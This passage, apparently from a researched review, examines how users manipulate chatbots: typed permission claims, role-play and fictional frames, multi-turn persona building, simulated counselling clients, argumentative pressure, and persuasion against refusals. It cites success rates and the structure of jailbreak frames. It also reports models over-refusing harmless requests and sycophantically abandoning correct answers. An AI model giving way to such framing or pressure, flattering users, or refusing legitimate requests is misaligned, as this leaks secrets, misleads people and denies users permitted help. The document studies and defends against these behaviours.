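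The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who mentioned their authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. One explanation is that people mention permission when they are asking for something that sounds dangerous. To test this, the researchers reworded requests to remove the mention of permission, and refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because they reworded requests that the models had already refused, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds. But the fall suggests that the claim itself made refusals more likely, perhaps because so many jailbreaks contain one.

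Stating permission seems to have hurt honest students and helped the attackers in the Talos logs. The models and settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but neither result is surprising if a model is guessing whether the claim is true. If a real tester and an impostor send identical messages in identical conversations, the model is equally likely to refuse either one. Training can raise or lower that probability only for both of them together.

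A model's refusals can also hinder defenders. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that when intruders broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response.

### Checking authority outside the model

The solution is to give the system information that a user can't simply type. Abbas and Xu argue that proof of identity must come from a separate security component, and that nothing the model writes in a conversation should create or change a user's permissions. In the museum's case, staff would log in, and the shop's software would apply the discount for them. The chatbot wouldn't need to hold the code, so a visitor couldn't get it from the chatbot with a story about her new job.

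AI companies now do something similar for security work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In OpenAI's examples, ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw. The same model writes it for a defender OpenAI has vetted, but won't run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group under stronger verification, will run it against a live target. Even with vetted access, safeguards still block activities such as stealing credentials and attacking other people's systems.

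Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also sets out three tiers, while the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out that approved specialists accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters. Under these programmes, a typed claim of permission matters much less because the account determines what the filters allow.

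Knowing who somebody is doesn't establish what they are allowed to do, however. A vetted tester can lie about which servers a client has agreed to let her attack, and a thief can take over her account, which is one reason OpenAI requires stronger login security from these users. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) draws a related distinction for AI agents that spend money. An outside check can confirm that a purchase meets the limits on amount, shop and time, but it can only estimate whether the purchase is what the user wanted, because no record of that exists.

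Outside checks can also fail to recognise valid permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails, the checks that approve or block an agent's actions, on the same operation with and without proper authorisation. Many of the blocks were not correct denials but happened because the review failed, for instance by producing a verdict in an unusable format. Adding a second reviewer removed some errors but also led to valid permissions being rejected. A museum that moves the decision out of the chatbot should therefore test the new check with real employees as well as impostors.

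## Role switching and hypothetical framings

A visitor can also try to get the discount code without claiming anything about herself, by asking the chatbot to play a retired cashier or write a story in which a cashier reads the code off a card. Neither request contains a claim the museum can check, and other visitors make similar requests in good faith.

### A different speaker or a different world

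When a request begins "imagine you are the museum's cashier", the chatbot still writes the words, but they are supposed to be the cashier's and to reflect his knowledge and scruples. A request that begins "suppose" or "in a story" changes the world the words describe, or their purpose. The museum in the story may have no rule about codes, and the reader presumably wants entertainment.

Many prompts combine a role switch with a hypothetical, but either can occur alone. The chatbot can play a cashier in the real museum, or work through a thought experiment in its own voice. The risk in a role switch is that the character doesn't share the chatbot's obligations. Hypotheticals carry a different risk, since part of the answer may also be true in the real world. For example, when the visitor asks what the chatbot would tell her if the code were public, a literal answer includes the sixteen-character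 code that works in the real shop.

### How often people use these moves

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) examined the tactics ordinary users had tried on chatbots. The researchers took single-turn prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They kept about 16,850 prompts that came from conversations a moderation filter had flagged and that also drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 then identified more than six tactics per prompt on average. "Role play" and "fictional character" were among the most common themes in its descriptions of these tactics, alongside coded language and the denial of ethical limits.

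Those themes come from a word cloud, which shows that certain words recur but not what share of prompts used them. The selection also favoured prompts that worked on a weak model and left out longer conversations.

Giarrusso and colleagues give a firmer count from students' attacks on an Italian model, though the students had been instructed to attack it. They found impersonation, fiction or a respectable-sounding purpose in 51.0% of the conversations. Students combined role play with other techniques 331 times, more often than any other technique, and in 240 of those cases the character was another AI with different rules. These framings succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 6.4% for conversations that used no technique.

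People who jailbreak chatbots aren't necessarily after anything dangerous. In a survey reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), users said they did it to explore the limits, to entertain themselves or to get information the chatbot had refused to give.

### Why a character may not refuse

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) starts with how developers train a chatbot. A network first learns to continue text that contains every kind of character, so it learns to write lines for all of them. Later training teaches it to write as one character, a helpful and harmless assistant who usually refuses dangerous requests. If a user supplies a different character, the most likely next line is whatever that character would say. For example, a retired cashier in a novel has no obvious reason to withhold a discount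 code.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument that developers never coherently define the assistant character, so the model fills it in with patterns from its training data.

Lu and colleagues measured the effect of personas by testing 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question, taken from an existing jailbreak collection, on three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers sent only the questions. The personas were characters likely to comply, and the researchers put them in the system prompt. A museum visitor can't write the system prompt, so her cashier persona would probably be less effective.

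A persona can also suppress a refusal late in the model's processing. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) artificially shifted the internal activity of two small models towards a compliant character, and Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 97% to 2%. Removing the compliant component at the same late layer restored the rate to 97%, while removing a random component did not help. Most of the replies that replaced refusals were incoherent or leaked only fragments, so the drop in refusals does not show an equal rise in usable harmful answers.

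A persona can reduce refusals even if it isn't a villain. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that, in simulated psychology experiments, either of two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. Both personas included personality traits, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having a role from that of the traits.

### How a fictional or professional frame changes the standard

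Characters in crime novels lie, threaten and steal, and a model that refused to write them would be of little use to crime novelists. Safety training therefore has to allow text in a story that it would discourage in advice. A harmful request inside a story resembles both the stories the model should write and the requests it should decline, so the surrounding words can determine whether the model complies.

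In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined the parts of such frames. They placed harmful requests from two standard benchmarks in four settings: academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and a historical case study. Each frame consisted of a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about how to answer. For each harmful request, they also wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without a frame and 0% to 10.4% with one.

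The researchers then tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and instructions. With no persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7, so the instructions alone produced about 15 points more compliance than the scenario alone. Adding the persona to both raised compliance by another 12.4 points. In these frames, at least, the persona mattered less than the instructions about what kind of answer to write.

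There are two ways this could happen inside the model. The frame could hide the harm, or the harm could register without stopping the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues compared them with a simple measure:

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

Here r is the difference between the model's average internal state on the harmful requests and on their harmless twins without a frame, and δ is the same difference inside the frame. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how far δ points in the direction of r. A score near 1 means the frame leaves the difference in that direction intact, and a score near 0 means almost none of it remains.

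When the frame had overturned a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers where the reply begins. When the model still refused, the score at those markers was 0.26 to 0.30. These figures are for one benchmark and the three models that had enough cases of both kinds. When the researchers added the missing difference back at the start of the reply, the models began refusing again, and in the best settings they refused every request.

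This favours the second explanation, that the model detects the harm but this has too little influence on its reply. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the scores are averages over many requests and don't show whether the model detected the harm in any one of them. In three of the four models, the researchers also removed a short standard system message when they added the frame, so the frame wasn't the only change. Gemma had no such message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

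### What later turns add

Over several turns, a visitor can establish a role before making her request, whereas a one-message attack has to do both at once. She asks the chatbot to be a cashier, then asks about his first day and his worst customer, and it answers in his voice. By the time she asks which code he used to type in, the context contains several replies in that voice, and refusing means dropping it. A story works in much the same way, since she only has to ask what happens next.

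Lu and colleagues measured how far a model had moved from its assistant character. They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer up to 1,200 prompts in each. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over the replies that fitted the role and used this average as the role's position. Positions differed most between evaluators and consultants on one side and ghosts and bards on the other. The researchers then subtracted the average position of the roles from that of the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The further a model's activity lies along it, the more assistant-like its current character is. Pushing the activity away from the assistant end also changed the models' behaviour, making them readier to take on other identities.

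In a second experiment, the user assigned a role and asked an unrelated question in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The researchers created 2,750 first turns and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The second reply was harmful more often when the first was further from the assistant end, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmful replies very rarely followed first replies at the assistant end. The role itself also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

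An early role can carry over into a later request, but it doesn't last indefinitely. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models strayed significantly from assigned roles within eight rounds, possibly because the opening instruction loses influence as the conversation gets longer. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models from DeepSeek and OpenAI told to be sarcastic became much milder over 100 turns, and all three models told to be cold became warmer.

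In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen began as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it answered the first unethical questions every time. Questions about the broker's past moved it further from its assistant persona, while ordinary requests for explanations brought it back. After enough of these requests, it refused the next harmful question in half of the runs. Across their longer conversations, the latest user message predicted well where the next reply would fall on the axis, but predicted poorly how far it would move from the previous reply. The model seems to stay in a role mainly while the user keeps addressing the character.

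### Persona drift and how to limit it

Researchers use "persona drift" for a model sliding out of either an assigned role or its default assistant character. The second kind can happen without an attack. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with coding and writing, but drifted steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Llama drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and ended up endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind.

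The researchers then limited the drift with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis and τ is a floor. If the activity is at or above the floor, the second term is zero and h stays the same. If it is below, the formula adds back the shortfall. The researchers set the floor at roughly the assistant's typical value and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

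Capping reduced harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% according to the paper, and by "roughly 50%" according to Anthropic's summary of it. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few settings raised some of them slightly. The capped Qwen still played the broker, but it steered questions towards legal alternatives or declined them.

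This result is promising but has limits. The personas originally succeeded at least 65% of the time, so a cut of nearly 60% would still leave them working about a quarter of the time or more. The researchers also chose the best setting by comparing results on these same tests, so a new test might show a smaller gain. None of the models was among the most capable available, and none used step-by-step reasoning. A museum that rents a model over the internet couldn't use capping, because it can't edit the model's internal activity. Capping would also do little about a visitor who gets the code by being friendly, because handing things to friendly colleagues is in character for an assistant.

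### A user who plays a counselling client

The user can also play a character. In *Do No Harm* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, April 2026), a model played a client seeking psychological counselling and tried to get eight other models to give harmful replies. The client has a history, a way of talking and distorted beliefs, all based on existing counselling dialogues. It doesn't claim any authority, and its harmful request comes across as a symptom.

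The attacking model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with its refusals removed. It changed its approach in response to the target's replies, for example from asking for reassurance to speaking in metaphors. A second model scored candidate messages by how likely they were to work. The targets included GPT-5.1 and two models trained for counselling.

The researchers scored the results in two ways. The first counts any reply other than a refusal as a failure, and by that measure the attack succeeded 67% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. That is a harsh standard for counselling, where a careful reply that urges someone to get help is often better than a refusal. The second, a safety score, gives half marks for cautious replies. Together, the two scores imply that the models accepted outright in only about 15% to 40% of cases. GPT-5.1 did not refuse in 74% of cases, but it accepted outright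 in only about 20%.

The second judge, GPT-4o, marked a reply unsafe if the chatbot gave harmful information, complied with the hidden goal, affirmed harmful behaviour out of sympathy or posed as a clinician. By this measure the attack succeeded 71% to 89% of the time. Its success rate against GPT-5.1 was 71%, compared with 44% for Crescendo. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 87.5% of 48 sampled exchanges.

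The client persona differed from other methods mainly in the kind of failure it produced. It elicited harmful information in 27% of cases, slightly less often than the best rival method (29%), but it elicited misplaced sympathy in 44%, compared with 25% for the next method. In 26.9% of the successful attacks, the chatbot's only fault was misplaced sympathy or posing as a clinician, so a filter that looks for dangerous instructions would miss these replies.

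Xu and colleagues also tested the attack with parts removed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate as judged by GPT-4o fell from 89% to 36% without the client persona, and to 55% with the persona but without the adaptive strategy. The persona also mattered more than the strategy on one of the counselling models. The persona condition covered the client's background, style and beliefs together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered most. SelfDefend, a defence in which another model checks the user's intent, lowered the success rate as judged by GPT-4o by only 5 to 18 points.

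### Why banning frames fails

Refusing every request that proposes a character or an imaginary world would block many legitimate uses. Novelists need villains, history teachers need people to argue for positions that are now repugnant, and philosophers have long reasoned about cases that would be terrible if they were real. The museum may itself want its chatbot to play a medieval merchant for visiting schoolchildren. Nearly all such requests are innocent, so even if a filter rarely made mistakes, most of the users it stopped would be honest.

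*Blind Refusal* (2026) describes how safety training already leads models to refuse harmless requests that share surface features with harmful ones. The word "story" is also a surface feature. A model that learned to treat it as a sign of harm would refuse many writers' harmless requests, while an attacker could choose another frame.

### Would the output be harmful outside the frame?

A role-play or hypothetical frame is weak evidence of whether a request is harmful, so the chatbot should decide based on the content it would provide. If it would be acceptable to give this user that content, in this conversation, had she asked for it without the character or story, the chatbot can play along, but the frame doesn't make unacceptable content acceptable.

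In the story about the cashier who reads the code off a card, the output fails if the chatbot includes the real code, because the visitor can copy it into the shop's checkout page. The chatbot can still write the story by inventing a code, or by saying only that the cashier squinted at the card and read the code out. This doesn't hurt the story, because readers can't tell a working code from an invented one.

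A pupil might ask the chatbot to play an eighteenth-century pickpocket for a school project on the museum's exhibition about old London. The pickpocket boasts about his trade and scorns honest work. The chatbot would never say these things in its own voice, but even outside the fiction, the monologue gives nobody any new means of stealing. The output is therefore acceptable, even though it combines a criminal persona with a fictional world.

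The test applies to more than information. Propaganda written for a novel fails if it would persuade people when copied out of the book. A companion character also fails if it encourages a distressed user to cut off her friends, because the encouragement is directed at a real person. Details that are harmless individually can be harmful together, so the chatbot has to apply the test to everything it has supplied in the conversation, including earlier chapters of the story.

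Developers can build the same separation into training data. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes a dataset that changes a scenario's goal while keeping its style, and changes the scenario while keeping the goal. A detector trained on such pairs may learn to respond to the goal rather than the frame. *WildTeaming* addressed over-refusal similarly, by including harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks among its 262,000 training examples.

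The main objection is that this test would cause over-refusal. Serious war novels and histories of poisoning describe weapons and poisons. A cautious model could treat almost any passage as open to misuse, and would end up writing fiction in which nothing bad happens convincingly. Chowdhury and colleagues' results give this objection some support. When they shifted the models' internal states to undo the effect of the scenario, harmful compliance fell, but refusals of the harmless twins rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

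The test sets the same standard for fiction as for a direct question. Anything the chatbot would tell a curious adult about the history of poisons can also go in a novel, and a character can hold any view the chatbot would be willing to describe. The novelist loses only working detail that the chatbot would also withhold from anyone who asked directly, and a scene can nearly always do without it. The internal edits were less precise than the test because they pushed every request towards refusal, regardless of what the answer would contain.

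That answers the objection only as far as the standard for direct questions is sensible. If a chatbot is too cautious about plain questions, it will be too cautious in fiction as well. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts that sound harmful but deserve an answer. A separate filter blocked 17.4% of them, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter can block a request before the model writes anything, when nobody can know whether the story would have contained a real code or an invented one.

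## Contradiction and emotional pressure

A visitor who can't get the discount code by telling a story can try an argument. She asks whether the chatbot is there to help the staff, and it says yes. She asks whether it can tell staff from visitors, and it says no. She then argues that she may well be staff, so by its own account it is turning away the people it is there to help.

Both admissions are true, but neither gives the chatbot a reason to hand over the code. A bank clerk who can't tell an honest caller from a fraudster should likewise withhold the account details. However, the admissions are now in the context in the chatbot's own words, and if it refuses, it has to explain why they don't matter.

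Even if the visitor had found a real contradiction, it would only show that the chatbot must drop one of the two statements. It should drop the remark about helping staff, because the museum's instruction takes priority over anything the chatbot said earlier. The manipulation succeeds when the chatbot treats its own concession as settled and revises the instruction instead.

The same tactic can also make a chatbot abandon a correct answer. Most of the research uses factual questions, because researchers can check the answers and nobody is harmed if the model switches to a wrong one.

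### Arguing a model out of a plain fact

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) used five facts that hardly anyone disputes: the Earth is round, people have landed on the Moon, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. In each conversation, the user denied one of these facts, the model rejected the denial, and the researchers then tried to persuade the model to accept it.

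The challenges were of four types. Epistemic challenges argued that the model knows nothing because it only repeats its training data. Relational challenges appealed to friendship and trust between the user and the model. Concession exploitation extended something the model had already admitted to the disputed fact. Meta-argumentative challenges criticised how the model argued without addressing the fact itself.

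The researchers first tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. Relational pressure alone made all eight give way, typically after three to eight turns. In February 2026 they tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these withstood appeals to friendship, even when the user threatened to end the conversation, so the researchers turned to philosophical arguments. A model would concede that its confidence merely reflected its training data, then accept that this applied to particular facts, and finally withdraw the fact in question. The researchers eventually got every model to give way, though the most resistant did so only after the user also criticised their style of arguing.

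The result shows that such paths exist, but not how often a user would find one. The researchers ran each test five times and counted a capitulation if it happened in any run, so a model that gave way once is counted the same as one that gave way every time. They also counted openly suspending judgement as capitulation. Declaring the Earth flat is a much worse mistake than declining to give the correct answer after a long lecture on scepticism, but the published results don't separate the two.

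The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of the procedure. In the methods section, the researchers choose their challenges according to the model's replies and stop as soon as it capitulates. The caption to the main results describes a fixed sequence of 20 challenges that continued whatever the model said. This makes it hard to interpret the number of turns a model lasted before capitulating.

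People can lose an argument without changing their minds. Someone who can't answer Zeno's paradoxes of motion still believes that things move. Sokol and colleagues note that the models did not respond this way at the point where they capitulated. The researchers didn't test people in the same conversations, so the contrast with people is a prediction. Even so, the museum's chatbot needs to be able to admit that it can't fault the visitor's reasoning and still keep the code private.

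### When the earlier reply is a refusal

If models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, an earlier refusal should help the defender. Til Jordan tested this in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, using a technique from social psychology in which someone asks for too much, accepts the refusal and then asks for less. The smaller request was for one negative opinion about a type of institution. The larger one, which the models nearly always declined, was to rank every member of the group, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

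Refusing a larger request first made some models more likely to answer a smaller one and others less likely. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when the user asked directly, and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58.8% to 43.3%. When the user started with an innocent question on the same topic and the model answered it, all nine models became less likely to comply with the next request, by 17.8 percentage points on average.

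Jordan suggests that a model keeps following the policy set out in its refusal. After declining to give an "objective" ranking, a model can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself, but after declining to provide instructions, it can't as easily provide part of them. This fits a second test with requests from public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. In that test, no model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger request, and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less compliant. By the same logic, a museum chatbot that has refused to reveal the code should also refuse to reveal its first eight characters. The explanation is plausible but tentative, since Jordan inferred it from the models' behaviour and the main results come from a single type of question.

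### Flatly denying a correct answer

A user can also say that the model is wrong without giving an argument. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts an early study by Laban and colleagues in which ten models, tested on seven tasks, changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked only whether they were sure.

*Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The questions came with images and covered university exams, mathematics and scientific charts. Whenever a model answered correctly, the user told it that it was wrong and asked it to check again. Average accuracy fell from 73.2% to 47.6% for OpenAI's o4-mini, from 67.8% to 41.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 69.3% to 40.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models abandoned roughly 35% to 42% of their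 correct answers and invented reasons for the change. In one example, a model that had correctly counted four people wearing hats then described a fifth.

The researchers used these results to build a new benchmark, GaslightingBench-R, of 1,025 questions, giving priority to those on which the three models had switched from right to wrong answers. When they tested the same models on this benchmark, accuracy fell by more than 53 points. That drop results from how the questions were chosen and shouldn't be taken as typical. The smaller drops on the original tests are better evidence, although all three models are now old.

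Even those smaller drops are hard to interpret. The user challenged only correct answers, so accuracy could only go down. The researchers also did not measure how many answers would have changed if the user had repeated the question without disputing the answer.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, supply that comparison for eleven recent models. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. Its causes probably include training on human ratings, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Huang and Zhang replayed the same question and the same first answer with and without a line of pushback, and calculated:

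Δ = average over questions of (r_pushback − r_control)

Here r is the share of replays in which the model's final answer differs from its first one. The control replay is identical except that it has no pushback, so Δ excludes answer changes that would have happened anyway.

On 240 short moral dilemmas, how often models changed their verdicts depended heavily on how the user pushed back. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly questioned the verdict without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted more to the mild question (21.7 points) than to the opinion (13.1). Across ten of the models, rankings under stated opinions were almost unrelated to rankings under challenges that offered no opinion (average correlation −0.01). A model that does well on one test of pushback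 may therefore do badly on the other.

The models also gave way much more often on dilemmas they had answered inconsistently when asked repeatedly. This is a reason for the museum to state plainly in the system prompt who counts as staff. If the prompt leaves this unclear, the chatbot probably starts out undecided, and a little pressure may be enough to sway it.

On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation under most of the civil pushback, and between 84.6% and 94.1% of the replies with visible working ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing working, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. A single flip rate would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's changes away from correct answers.

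### Emotional and social pressure

The widest comparison of different kinds of pressure is *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, February 2026), which tested nine reasoning models on 700 multiple-choice questions. After each correct answer, the user sent eight follow-ups in random order. In two, the user simply challenged the answer. In the others, the user suggested a wrong answer, said their trust was hurt, insulted the model, claimed expertise, claimed that most people disagreed, or agreed with a wrong answer as if the model had given it.

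The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave a wrong answer at some point in 30 of 621 conversations (5%), and GPT-5.1 in 33 of 578 (6%). DeepSeek-R1 did so in 260 of 643 (40%) and Claude 4.5 in 347 of 664 (52%), although Claude was the most accurate before the pressure began. *PARROT* (2025) reports a similar spread for false claims, with differences of up to twentyfold between models and a rate of only 4% for GPT-5.

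Many of the failures were temporary. In every model, the most common pattern was to give wrong answers for at least two turns and then return to the right one. To compare the models, Li, Krishnan and Padman used a score that penalises early mistakes most:

score = s_0 + s_1γ + s_2γ² + …

Each s is 1 if the answer at that turn is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and γ lies between 0 and ½. Because γ is below ½, a mistake at one turn lowers the score more than mistakes at all later turns combined. All of the nine models except Claude 4.5 scored significantly better than GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning. If a chatbot reveals a secret such as a discount code, it makes no difference when this happens or whether the chatbot apologises and recovers in later turns, because the user already has the code.

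Li, Krishnan and Padman found that suggesting a wrong answer produced the highest or second-highest flip rate in every model. *Not One Belief* (2026) offers a likely reason: on short factual questions, almost all of the persuasive effect comes from the answer the user names. Claims of expertise were the least effective in most models. Li, Krishnan and Padman think such claims may arouse suspicion, but the claims they tested also never named an alternative answer, which could explain much of the difference. The result doesn't carry over to claims of permission, because an expert's opinion about a fact differs from a manager's authority to change a rule.

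The researchers sorted the failures into five modes:

| Failure mode | What preceded it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | A plain challenge | 338 |
| Social conformity | Claimed expertise, claimed consensus or false agreement | 337 |
| Emotional susceptibility | Hurt trust or an insult | 278 |
| Reasoning fatigue | No particular message; answers grew unstable over the conversation | 239 |
| Suggestion hijacking | A suggested wrong answer | 155 |

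Self-doubt and social conformity make up half of the 1,347 failures, but this share is little evidence of which pressures work best. For each of the nine models, the counts for the four categories other than fatigue add up exactly to the number of conversations with a flip, so fatigue seems to be a second label on conversations already counted. Without fatigue, self-doubt and conformity account for 61% of the cases. Five of the eight follow-ups (62.5%) fall into these two categories, so they are about as common as they would be if every follow-up worked equally well.

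The models were vulnerable to different kinds of pressure. Claude 4.5 was particularly sensitive to the claim that most people disagreed. The GPT models were mostly unaffected by that claim but were more vulnerable to hurt feelings and rudeness. Grok-4.1 was especially vulnerable to suggested answers, which accounted for 44 of its 92 conversations with a flip.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of nine models, found that emotional appeals added little to repetition. Every persuasive message named a wrong answer, and most added an argument or an appeal. Repeating the wrong answer over three turns overturned 32.2% of the correct answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Adding an emotional appeal raised this to about 34%, and adding evidence raised it to 40.9%. With seven small open models, repetition alone succeeded 76.0% of the time, and adding emotional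 appeals reduced this to about 66%. Insults were also the weakest form of pressure in Huang and Zhang's moral dilemmas.

Emotion may matter more when the user wants comfort or praise, so a tearful visitor to the museum's website may get a lot of sympathy but no code. The simulated counselling clients mentioned earlier received misplaced sympathy more often than harmful information. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored eight Gemini models for sycophancy from 1 (none) to 5. When the models had no protective instructions, their responses to demands for praise averaged 3.27, and their responses to requests for help with unethical acts averaged 1.72. This is weak evidence, because a Gemini model did the scoring and the people who checked it were Keough and his acquaintances, including family members. The higher score for praise is unsurprising, though, because praising a user doesn't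 conflict with a model's safety training.

### Persuasion aimed at refusals

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled experiment on refusals. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. For each of seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on influence, they wrote a prompt that used the principle and a similar one that didn't. They ran every combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

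| Principle | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (acting in line with earlier behaviour) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (what others do) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (such as time pressure) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (such as praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (returning a favour) | 24% | 31% |

Overall compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant. The models sometimes detected the tactic, and one wrote in its private reasoning that the user was "trying to butter me up".

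The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, because persuasion has no visible effect if the answer is always the same. The absolute rates are therefore not typical of dangerous requests. The researchers also warn that the results depend on the wording and don't rank the principles in general.

Commitment had the largest effect and is the closest to the contradiction move. It was a short staged request, in which the user asked an easier, related question and made the real request after the model answered. In the published example, the comparison prompt had no earlier exchange. The increase therefore includes everything a related answer adds to the context, such as a pattern to continue, and can't all be attributed to pressure to be consistent. The content of the earlier answer clearly matters, since Jordan's innocent warm-up questions had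 the opposite effect.

In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), the same group's preliminary version of the study, persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, took the smaller effect in the later study as a sign in 2026 that newer models are harder to sway. That may be right, but the earlier study also included a milder request, to insult the user, which may explain part of the difference.

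Longer persuasion can work on stronger models too. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model playing the user could persuade other models within five turns to write essays that they refuse to write when asked directly.

### Whether flipping on facts predicts flipping on safety

If a model that abandons facts under pressure also abandoned its refusals, developers could test for the second problem with harmless questions. Tan and colleagues come closest to checking this link directly. They used the same persuasion on the same nine models with two sets of questions, one on professional and academic knowledge and one on safety, where each question had one safe answer. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that were wrong after three turns of misleading persuasion.

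| Model | Knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 67.8% | 44.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73.3% | 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 83.1% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.2% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 94.2% |
| Average | 79.3% | 52.2% |

Every model kept its safe answers more often than its factual ones. The order of the models is similar in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. For these models, flipping on facts was a useful warning sign that they would also give up safe answers, but a poor guide to how many. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 gave up nearly the same share of factual answers, yet Qwen2.5 gave up almost three times as many safe ones.

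All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing the safe option in a multiple-choice question isn't the same as refusing a request. The evidence from newer models is less direct and less encouraging. Opus 5 hardly changed its answers under any pushback in Huang and Zhang's moral dilemmas, yet in Jordan's experiment it complied more than twice as often after it had refused a larger request. Those requests were not dangerous, but the contrast shows that a model whose stated opinions are stable can still be swayed in what it refuses. In Keough's audit, whether a Gemini model had refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in its sycophancy scores. If two kinds of pushback on the same moral question rank models in unrelated orders, a single sycophancy score is unlikely to predict whether a model will keep refusing under pressure.

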